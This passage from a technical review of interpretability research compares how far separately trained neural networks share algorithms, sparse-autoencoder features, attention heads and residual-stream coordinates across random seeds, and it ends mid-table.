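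Their networks added the numbers 0 to 30 and had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. To compare how many neurons each network used, they calculated an effective number from the strength aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

If two of four neurons have a strength of 1 and the others have 0, the effective number of neurons is 2² / 2 = 2. With standard training, the first layer had an effective number of about 154. Adjusting training so that every neuron received a learning signal of equal size raised it to 254. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, but the networks still passed the checks for the same algorithm. The effective number varied little between seeds.

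Researchers also have to choose coordinates before comparing algorithms. Earlier work had reported that transformers use all frequencies for modular multiplication, unlike for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traces this to the order in which the numbers were listed. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵ = 5. If we list the numbers by exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and the apparent difference between the two algorithms disappears.

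Applied to the Clock and the Pizza, the evidence supports a different verdict at each level:

| Level of description | Zhong and colleagues' two circuits | Sibling runs of one design |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same |
| A few waves that together single out the answer | Same | Same |
| Shape of the first layer's inputs | Same in the published examples | Mostly the same |
| How logits depend on a − b | Different on average, with overlap | Can vary by degrees |
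| Frequencies | Can differ | Different |

The claim of a single algorithm therefore holds at the second and third levels but not at the fourth. Differences at the fourth level can affect accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues left their networks with only one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers being added, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. A researcher who knew only that both networks combine approximate cosets could not have predicted this contrast.

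Explicit definitions of an algorithm can still give opposite answers for the same pair of networks. Sager and colleagues treat the Pizza as an alternative computation and checked that none of their networks used it. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.976 in every run, far above the range for Pizzas. Zhong and colleagues' two networks use different algorithms by Sager and colleagues' definition but the same algorithm by McCracken and colleagues' definition.

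## Whether dictionaries of features differ because the networks do

Researchers can say which algorithm a small network uses for addition because they have a list of candidates from mathematics. They have no such list for language, so they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model's activations and treat the SAE's latents, together called a dictionary, as candidate features. They could then compare two language models by comparing their dictionaries.

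Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different seeds learn different dictionaries, but the main experiments don't show that separately trained networks differ inside, because they involve only one network. Researchers freeze a trained language model, collect its activations and train several SAEs on them, changing only the SAE's seed. The variation must therefore come from the SAEs, or from the lack of a single correct way to decompose the activations into features.

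### How many latents two dictionaries share

Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million weights. All the SAEs received the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents.

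The threshold has some basis in the data. The matched pairs fall into two clusters, close counterparts and poor matches, and Paulo and Belrose at first called the latents in the second cluster "orphans". According to a post by EleutherAI, their research group, a threshold of 0.7 excludes over 99% of the latents whose two matchings disagree. However, the post gives the shared portion as 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same MLP, so a ten-point gap between two such figures means little.

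Training more SAEs reveals only some of the missing counterparts. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that approaches zero. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, shared only 30% of their latents.

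Some orphans are interpretable, so a single run can miss features that a researcher would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent after reading examples of text that activate it. The model then used the description to judge which of 200 other passages, half of which activate the latent, would do so. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the model was right 86.5% of the time using its description. The latent's partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. This example was hand-picked, and latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions on average.

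Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima, or dictionaries that no small change improves. The seed determines which one training reaches. TopK may increase the differences, because its output jumps whenever one latent displaces another among the k largest.

According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had found more overlap, with over 90% of latents shared between seeds. They note that those SAEs had fewer latents and used a ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. The number of latents is probably not the main reason for the higher overlap. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained one of the earlier sets of SAEs with 46,080 latents. About 26,000 of these remained active in the SAE they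 examined most closely, not far below the 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the L1 penalty when they compared types of SAE on GPT-2.

Braun and colleagues show that consistency also depends on what the SAE has to reproduce. Their ordinary SAEs, which reconstruct activations, learned similar features from different seeds. When they instead trained SAEs only to preserve GPT-2's output probabilities after the reconstruction replaced the original activations, the features differed considerably between seeds. The features became similar again when the SAE also had to preserve the activations of later layers. As in the argument from underspecification, many dictionaries lead to the same outputs, and additional training requirements narrow the choice.

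### Latents that reappear and latents that do not

A single percentage cannot tell us whether every latent is somewhat unreliable or a minority is very unreliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 to find out. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and only the initial weights differed. For each latent i in one SAE, they estimated the probability that it reappears:

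p(i) = (number of other SAEs with a latent whose decoder cosine to i is at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the latents in this kind of SAE were stable and 10% were unstable.

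Unstable latents tend to respond to the spelling of words. A typical unstable latent is described as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and a typical stable one as "the phrase 'so as to'" and similar constructions. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

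Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the latents matter by setting some of them to zero. They measured how much explained variance the SAE's reconstruction lost, and how much GPT-2's next-token loss changed when the reconstruction replaced its activations. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did little harm compared with removing the stable ones. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a rare latent could still matter a great deal on the few inputs that activate it.

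The researchers also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, so whether latents reappear depends on something GPT-2 learned. But many latents from the untrained network still received high-scoring descriptions. This weakens the evidence from interpretable orphans, because a good description doesn't show that a latent corresponds to anything the network learned.

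### The same space along different axes

When a latent fails to reappear, the other SAE may have missed that part of the activations or described it with different directions. Suppose that some activations vary within a plane. One SAE has the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first SAE writes the activation (3, 1) as

3 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1)

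and the second writes it, apart from rounding, as

2.83 · (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 · (0.71, −0.71)

When an activation's coordinates are both positive and the first is larger, the two SAEs do equally well, and each needs two active latents. They describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, and these activations give no reason to prefer either pair.

In this plane, each direction still has a cosine of 0.71 with its closest counterpart, which is just enough for a match at a threshold of 0.7. In more dimensions, the closest counterparts can be less similar. The directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3 are at right angles to each other and span three-dimensional space, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any of the three ordinary axes. A researcher using the same threshold would conclude that the two dictionaries have nothing in common.

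Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They measured how many dimensions a set of decoder directions effectively occupies, using the set's singular values σ, which describe how far it extends along each of its main axes:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qₖ log qₖ), where qₖ = σₖ / Σσ

If two singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 2. For equally large sets of latents, the effective rank was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for stable ones. The unstable latents are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions, though still about 450 to 500.

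The unstable latents lie in largely the same part of the space in every run. The main axes of one SAE's unstable latents captured those of a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own axes did. This result alone is not conclusive, because a subspace this large would capture much of any set of directions by chance. But Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier on one SAE to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked about as well on other SAEs.

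Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in random directions and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were more alike across seeds than chance would predict. So a shared plane is enough to produce unstable latents. They concede that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

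### Why the reported figures differ

The figures of 30% and 0.75 measure the same kind of thing and seem to conflict. If latents reappear with an average probability of 0.75, about 75% of the latents in one SAE should have a match in another. But the experiments behind the figures differ in several ways. The table also includes a result from *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues that dictionaries can be quite consistent.

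| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | As above | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Any latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean decoder cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |

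The matching rule probably accounts for part of the gap. Paulo and Belrose's condition on the encoder is stricter, so two latents that write the same direction but detect it differently would count as a match for Gerasimov and colleagues but not for them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a loose count and a strict count separately for this reason. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, each found that it hardly matters whether latents are paired one to one or matched to their nearest neighbour.

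The 0.80 from Song and colleagues is an average similarity, not a share of latents. Still, about 83% of their matched pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58, so their dictionaries do seem more consistent than Paulo and Belrose's. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each type of SAE to maximise consistency. Rarer features were less consistent. Latents active on fewer than about 2.4 in a million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents. But only 127 latents were this rare, so they account for little of the overall disagreement.

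Dictionary size and model matter too, though not always in the same direction:

| Change to the SAE | Overlap in Paulo and Belrose's experiments | Stability in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| More latents | Lower | Depends on the model and layer |
| More latents active at a time | Lower | Lower |
| Longer training | Higher | Higher, but about 8% of latents remain unstable |
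| ReLU with L1 penalty instead of TopK | Higher | Higher, with worse reconstruction |

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that SAEs diverge as they grow therefore does not hold for every model and layer.

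Studies also disagree about the activation function. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU with an L1 penalty, the opposite of what the table shows. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose suggested dead latents, which never activate, as a partial explanation. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the ReLU SAEs did have many rarely active latents with poor matches, and leaving these out could change the ranking.

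### Whether there is one correct dictionary

Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such features canonical units. If such a list existed and SAEs found it, every run should produce the same dictionary.

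Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary rather than the seed. When they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, many of them improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in an SAE with 768 had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to it.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because some of their latents are combinations. A small SAE might represent a blue square with one latent for "blue" and one for "square", while a larger SAE can use a single latent for "blue square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. It explained only 55% of the variance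 in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. But if the features found depend on the dictionary size a researcher chooses, a network has no single list of features to compare between runs.

Song and colleagues reply that dictionaries can be consistent under the right conditions. They adapt a theorem about sparse codes, which have at most k active entries. If two dictionaries each map different sparse codes to different activations, and both reconstruct enough data perfectly, they must be identical apart from the order and scaling of their entries.

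The theorem's conditions are far from those in practice. Real SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs explained about 89% of the variance. The theorem also assumes k · C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of latents, k is the number active at a time, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n latents. With 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, this is more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Fewer may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

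In simulations, Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. The average cosine between the true features and their matches was 0.95, but between two SAEs it was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature and different runs used the spare latents differently. An SAE can therefore find nearly all of a network's features and still match another SAE poorly. With 80 latents for 800 features, both averages were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60.

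### Making dictionaries more consistent

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a stability of only about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on a vision model. It proposes restricting the directions an SAE can learn by building every dictionary entry as a weighted average of representative data points. The resulting dictionaries were about as stable as those from older dictionary learning methods, which reconstruct less accurately than SAEs.

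Brzozowski and Chung argue that this stability comes from the starting point. In the archetypal experiments, all runs began with the same dictionary, so the distance between them was zero before training. When they started the runs from different random dictionaries, two archetypal SAEs ended with an average distance (1 minus the cosine) of about 0.35 between nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs also started at random. Agreement at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of stability unless the runs began with different dictionaries.

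Brzozowski and Chung also found that a shared offset can inflate cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. The data points that form the archetypal dictionary share such an offset. Subtracting the mean reduced their average cosine on Pythia-160M from 0.36 to 0.002.

The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, also all started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team. Balagansky and colleagues had successfully used these SAEs to match latents between adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depends on the shared seed.

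Other methods change how the SAE finds its code. An ordinary encoder computes the code in a single step, which is fast but inexact, and the errors then affect the dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder and solve a small optimisation problem for each activation x:

minimise ½‖x − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ Σ aⱼ over all a with no negative entries

They then recalculate the nonzero entries without the penalty λ, which makes them too small, and update the dictionary. They also penalise pairs of similar directions that are active together, to keep the dictionary from filling up with duplicates.

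Across two vision models and two small language models, the average cosine similarity between matched entries from different seeds was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six types of SAE but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The gain over the best competitor was larger for the activations of matched entries, which had a correlation of 0.78, or 13.3% higher. The method takes longer to train, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of weights.

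A consistency score can be misleading. In one of their checks, removing the penalty on similar directions raised the score on a vision model from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 entries were duplicates. On artificial data, though, more consistent methods tended to recover the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of SAEs from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained few unstable latents. During that training, however, some of its latents became less likely to reappear, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

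### What this implies for sibling networks

Two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different latents, so a comparison of sibling networks needs a baseline from several SAEs trained on one network, with the same size, training data and matching rule. Suppose that 35% of latents match between SAEs trained on two siblings, and 42% match between two SAEs trained on just one of them. Most of the mismatch between the siblings would then have arisen without any difference between the networks, and only the gap of seven percentage points could be evidence that they differ.

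Researchers also need to align the two networks' coordinates before comparing decoder directions, since one residual stream may be a rotation of the other. They could instead compare which tokens activate each latent. Giving both SAEs the same seed to reduce noise is risky, because latents that barely move during training may match only because they started in the same place. Researchers could also use one network's SAE on the other network, which removes the SAE's seed from the comparison.

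*PhysSAE* (2026) varies the network's seed and the SAE's seed separately, though in networks that solve physics equations rather than in language models. When three SAEs were trained on the same network from different seeds, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was only about 0.35. But a measure of how localised causal effects are within the dictionary was stable across separately trained networks. So the properties of a dictionary as a whole can be reproducible even if its individual latents are not.

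A match between siblings is more informative than a mismatch if the SAEs started from different seeds. But Braun and colleagues warn that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computation, so the SAEs of sibling networks could match because the networks share their data. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because the same kind of text produced few stable latents in the experiment with an untrained GPT-2.

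A mismatch between two networks' latents is informative once researchers know which latents are stable across SAE seeds. If a latent appears in nearly every SAE trained on one network but in none trained on another with the same architecture and data, the SAE's seed is unlikely to be the cause. For unstable latents, researchers can compare the subspaces they span, since these are reproducible within a single network even where the individual directions are not.

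## How much of a language model's interior matches across seeds

Researchers have to train a language model more than once to see how far separately trained models differ, because dictionaries from a single network cannot show this. Early work compared single neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, and found that only a small minority do. This fits older results from image classifiers, where most units in the later layers had no close counterpart. More recent studies compare larger parts of the network, mainly attention heads and the residual stream.

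### How consistent attention heads are

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 transformers to find out whether each attention head has a counterpart in other runs. They trained 50 runs of each of 24 small architectures, which had two, four or eight layers, on two billion tokens. They also trained five runs of each of two versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on nine billion tokens.

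A head's stability, measured on 100 prompts, is the average cosine similarity between its attention pattern and its best match in the same layer of the other runs. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, about 0.70 in the fifth, and higher again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

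A stability of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads match. Attention weights are never negative, so even two very different heads have a positive similarity. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, while another attends only to the previous token. The first token can only attend to itself. On a prompt of three tokens, the two patterns, with one row per token, are

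even = [1; 1/2, 1/2; 1/3, 1/3, 1/3]

previous = [1; 1, 0; 0, 1, 0]

The products of matching entries add up to 1.83, and the lengths of the two lists are √1.83 and √3, so the cosine is 0.78. For a prompt of n tokens, the general formula is

cosine = √[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n]

This gives 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for fifty.

Stability fell sharply when the team lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 words. They attribute this to the more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but part of the fall may come from the same arithmetic in the measure. The two heads in the example behave the same way at every length, and their similarity still falls by more than half.

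The dip in the middle layers also has more than one possible cause. Each head is scored by its best match in another run, so a layer full of similar heads scores well even if no head has a counterpart of its own. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were the least similar to others in their own layer, while heads in the early and late layers were more alike. One could test this explanation by comparing a head's best match in another run with its best match among the other heads in its own layer. If the match across runs is no closer than the match within the layer, a high score shows only that the layer's heads are alike.

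Little of the instability comes from heads moving to a different layer in another run. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, stability rose only slightly. The best match for most heads was still in the same layer, although heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, had a larger effect. Bali and colleagues trained half the architectures with Adam and half with AdamW, a version that adds weight decay. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all models without MLPs, but made little difference in two- and four-layer models with MLPs. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimizer.

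For GPT-2 small, the learning rate also differed (0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW), so weight decay may not fully explain that result. The smaller models kept the same learning rate, so their comparison is cleaner. It shows that agreement between seeds depends on training settings as well as on architecture and data, and that this agreement may not be apparent from a model's performance.

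The team tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 architectures with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Large query weights can concentrate a head's attention on a few tokens, and two concentrated patterns that differ have a lower cosine similarity than two diffuse ones. Weight decay may therefore raise stability partly by making attention more diffuse.

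The researchers tested whether the unstable heads matter by setting one head's output to zero at a time and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, removing an unstable head tended to do more harm than removing a stable one from the same layer. The correlations were small and noisy, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, some of the differences between runs are in parts that matter for the model's predictions. Unstable SAE latents, by contrast, contributed little to GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text.

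### When and where a head appears

Two runs can contain heads that do the same job in different places. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), Trott distinguishes several senses in which two networks might have the same circuit. The circuit's parts may do the same thing, appear at the same time in training, sit in the same layer, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, but its layer matters because a head can use only what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, and no renumbering or rotation can move it to another layer.

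*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined the timing and position of heads that attend to the previous token, which the induction circuit needs. The study used nine of the PolyPythias runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It scored each head by the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it, measured on ten English stories.

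High-scoring heads appeared at nearly the same time across runs, after about 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens) at all four model sizes. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variance in each run's highest score. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

The curves of two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, but this overstates how closely they match, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once will correlate strongly. Trott also measured the heads at only 16 points in training, most of them in the first 1,000 steps and each about twice as late as the one before, so differences of a few hundred steps between seeds would hardly show.

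The positions of heads varied more between runs. The smallest model, Pythia-14M, has six layers with four heads each. Its previous-token heads tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split for heads that help interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", which shows that the lamb is food. The head that did this most strongly was in layer 3 in about half of the nine Pythia-14M runs and in layer 4 in the rest. In both groups, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. When the researchers disabled two of these heads in the main Pythia-14M model, it distinguished word meanings less well. They did not repeat this test on the nine other runs, so the only evidence that the heads have the same function in every run is their attention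 patterns.

These two results may describe the same heads. Both studies used the same nine Pythia-14M runs. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the main model attended mostly to "of", so it behaves largely like a previous-token head.

The cause of the split is also uncertain. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the runs, changed both the initial weights and the batch composition, so either could determine the layer. Rivière and Trott instead describe the runs as trained on an identical sequence of batches, which would leave the initial weights as the only difference.

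Van der Wal and colleagues also trained separate classifiers for each run to read seven kinds of linguistic information from its activations, including parts of speech and sentiment. Accuracy improved at about the same stage in every run, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Sibling runs therefore make similar information available, but they could still represent it with different features, because each run's simple classifiers were free to find the information in any direction.

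### Whether one rotation links two residual streams

The residual stream combines the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, so it could be similar across runs even if the individual heads are not. Bali and colleagues compared the residual streams of their runs with CKA and found them consistently more stable than the heads. But the two scores are hard to compare, because CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions and can be inflated when there are few inputs, and this test used only 100 prompts.

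McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes the stronger claim that sibling runs compute the same function but their residual streams differ by a random rotation. The evidence comes from nine runs of Pythia-70m, which has six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, and from several runs of a two-layer transformer trained to check bracket sequences.

McCann first trained an SAE on one run's activations and applied it to another run's. On Pythia-70m, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 at seven points in the network. It was negative from the third layer on, which is worse than guessing the mean. A rotation between the two runs' activations would produce such a failure, because the SAE's latents would respond to directions that represent something else in the second run. The SAE also adds a constant offset learned from the first run. If one run's activations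 average (10, 0) and the other's average (0, 10), this offset alone could put the reconstruction far from its target. A negative score is therefore weak evidence that the features themselves differ.

McCann then subtracted each run's mean activation and used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that brings the second run's activations closest to the first run's on the same text. With the first run's SAE applied to the rotated activations, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia-70m. In the bracket network, it rose from below zero to between 0.97 and 0.99.

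To test whether the rotation is random, McCann measured its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. For any rotation in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = ‖R‖² + ‖I‖² − 2 tr R = 2d − 2 tr R

because the squared entries of R add up to d, as do those of I. The trace, tr R, is the sum of R's diagonal entries. In a random rotation, positive and negative entries mostly cancel, so the trace is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. The distance is therefore close to √(2d), which is 32 for d = 512. McCann fitted 56 rotations on Pythia-70m. They had an average distance of 31.99, and the middle 80% lay between 31.94 and 32.03.

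This is strong evidence that the runs have almost no coordinates in common. If just 20 directions had stayed the same and the rest were random, the trace would be about 20 and the distance about 31.4. The bracket networks show how sensitive the measure is. With d = 64, a random rotation should lie about 11.3 from the identity, but the distances ranged from 10.80 to 11.25 even for runs that shared no trained weights. The lowest value implies a trace of 5.7, nearly six standard deviations above zero. A likely reason is that all these networks share a fixed code for a token's position, which takes up six dimensions.

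Renumbering the units can also put a run at a distance of √(2d), because the matrix for a reordering that moves every unit has only zeros on its diagonal. McCann tested whether the fitted rotation was just a reordering and found that the closest reordering was 29.6 away from it, about as far as expected for a random matrix.

Every rotation in 512 dimensions consists of rotations in separate planes, each by its own angle. McCann also compared these angles with those of random rotations. The p-value was about 1.000 in all 56 cases, but this result adds less evidence than it seems to. If the test's assumptions held, random rotations would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values this uniformly high suggest that the test wrongly treats the angles as independent, since the angles in a random rotation tend to be spaced apart.

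### What the recovered reconstruction shows

A high reconstruction score after rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. McCann gave the bracket network's SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations but none of their features, and the SAE still explained between 0.94 and 0.98 of the variance. The rotated activations of a sibling run scored only slightly higher, between 0.976 and 0.990. Most of the recovery could therefore come from rotating the sibling run's activations so that their high-variance directions match the first run's. McCann reports no such baseline for Pythia-70m.

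A better test is whether each latent becomes active on the same tokens in both runs. McCann applied the same SAE to both, so that differences between SAE seeds would not affect the comparison, and correlated each latent's values between the runs. The table gives the average correlation over latents, which varied between points in the network.

| Networks | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
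| Bracket networks | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The rotation clearly helps, but a correlation of 0.44 means that a latent's values in one run account for only about 19% of the variance in its values in the other. On Pythia-70m, between 15% and 51% of latents reached a correlation above 0.5. These figures are hard to reconcile with McCann's claim that the rotation leaves little unexplained. They may understate the similarity, though, because a small error in the activations can push a latent below the threshold at which it becomes active.

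The rotation might also fit the text used to estimate it better than other text. McCann fitted it on a single batch and does not report a test on a separate one. Overfitting is probably minor on Pythia-70m, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 free values and McCann's activations for 65,536 tokens contain more than 33 million numbers. But neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so these numbers are not independent. A test on new text would take little work.

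McCann also used this method to compare Pythia-70m after 3,000 training steps with the same run after 143,000 steps, at one layer. A rotation raised the SAE's explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.907 on the activations it was trained on. Surprisingly, 0.73 is lower than any of the scores between finished sibling runs. The network's features may have changed during training in ways that no rotation can undo, but this was one comparison in one run.

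### Why the dictionaries matched before rotation

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each run and compared the decoder directions without any rotation. On Pythia-70m, the average cosine similarity between latents in the intermediate layers and their best matches in the other run was 0.91 to 0.93, and at least 99% of these latents had a match above 0.5. McCann concludes that the decoder directions agree across runs while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

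This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation of the activations. An SAE reconstructs activations from its decoder directions, so if the activations rotate, those directions should rotate with them. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.04, and even the best match among the 4,096 latents in these SAEs would typically reach only about 0.16.

The high match could be explained by the two SAEs sharing an initialization, especially if many latents never became active and so kept their initial weights. McCann does not report whether the SAEs shared one. The match across networks is also much higher than the 42% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found were shared between two SAEs trained on one network. They used a stricter matching rule and a different type of SAE, so the contrast is only suggestive.

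Retraining the SAEs from different seeds could settle the question. If the similarity fell to about 0.16, the original match would have come from the shared seed. Until then, the match is poor evidence that sibling runs share features, or for McCann's claim that decoders and encoders behave differently. The failed reconstruction and its recovery after rotation do not depend on this comparison, because they use only one SAE.

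### Steering vectors

If two runs differ by a rotation, an intervention made for one should work on the other only after the same rotation. McCann tested whether steering vectors fail without the rotation. A steering vector is the difference between a network's average activations on two kinds of text, such as positive and negative sentences. Researchers add it to the residual stream to push the output towards one kind.

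In the bracket networks, some directions transferred between runs better than others. McCann had copied the input and output weights from one run into the others and frozen them. A vector that changed the network's count of open brackets worked about as well in the sibling runs as in the original. Another, which made the network less likely to call a sequence invalid, needed about four times the strength in the siblings. A third, for closing brackets, reduced the siblings' accuracy by 0.183 at a strength that had no effect in the original run. McCann's explanation is that the shared output weights fix some directions and leave others free to rotate.

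The Pythia-70m runs share no trained weights. McCann made vectors in one run for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, each from 20 sentences of each kind, and added them unchanged to the other runs. There they altered the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. It measures how much the output changed and cannot show that the vector pushed the sentiment the opposite way. Comparing the vectors with random ones of the same length would show whether they did anything more specific than disturb the network.

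The second half of the prediction is still open. McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it on another run, but tested only unrotated vectors. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, lists better steering with rotated vectors among the predictions whose failure could prove the account wrong.

### Whether seeds differ only by a rotation

Attention heads provide a test of the rotation claim that does not require fitting anything. A head decides how much token i attends to token j from the product

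score = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' residual-stream vectors, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. Suppose a second network has the same residual stream rotated by R, so that it contains Rxᵢ instead of xᵢ. To compute the same function, its query weights must be W_Q Rᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation. Then W_Q RᵀR xᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and the same holds for the key weights. Every score stays the same, and so does the attention pattern.

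If two runs differed only by a rotation and the numbering of their parts, each head would thus have a perfect match in the same layer of the other run. The measurements point to larger differences:

| Measurement | If only coordinates differ | Result |
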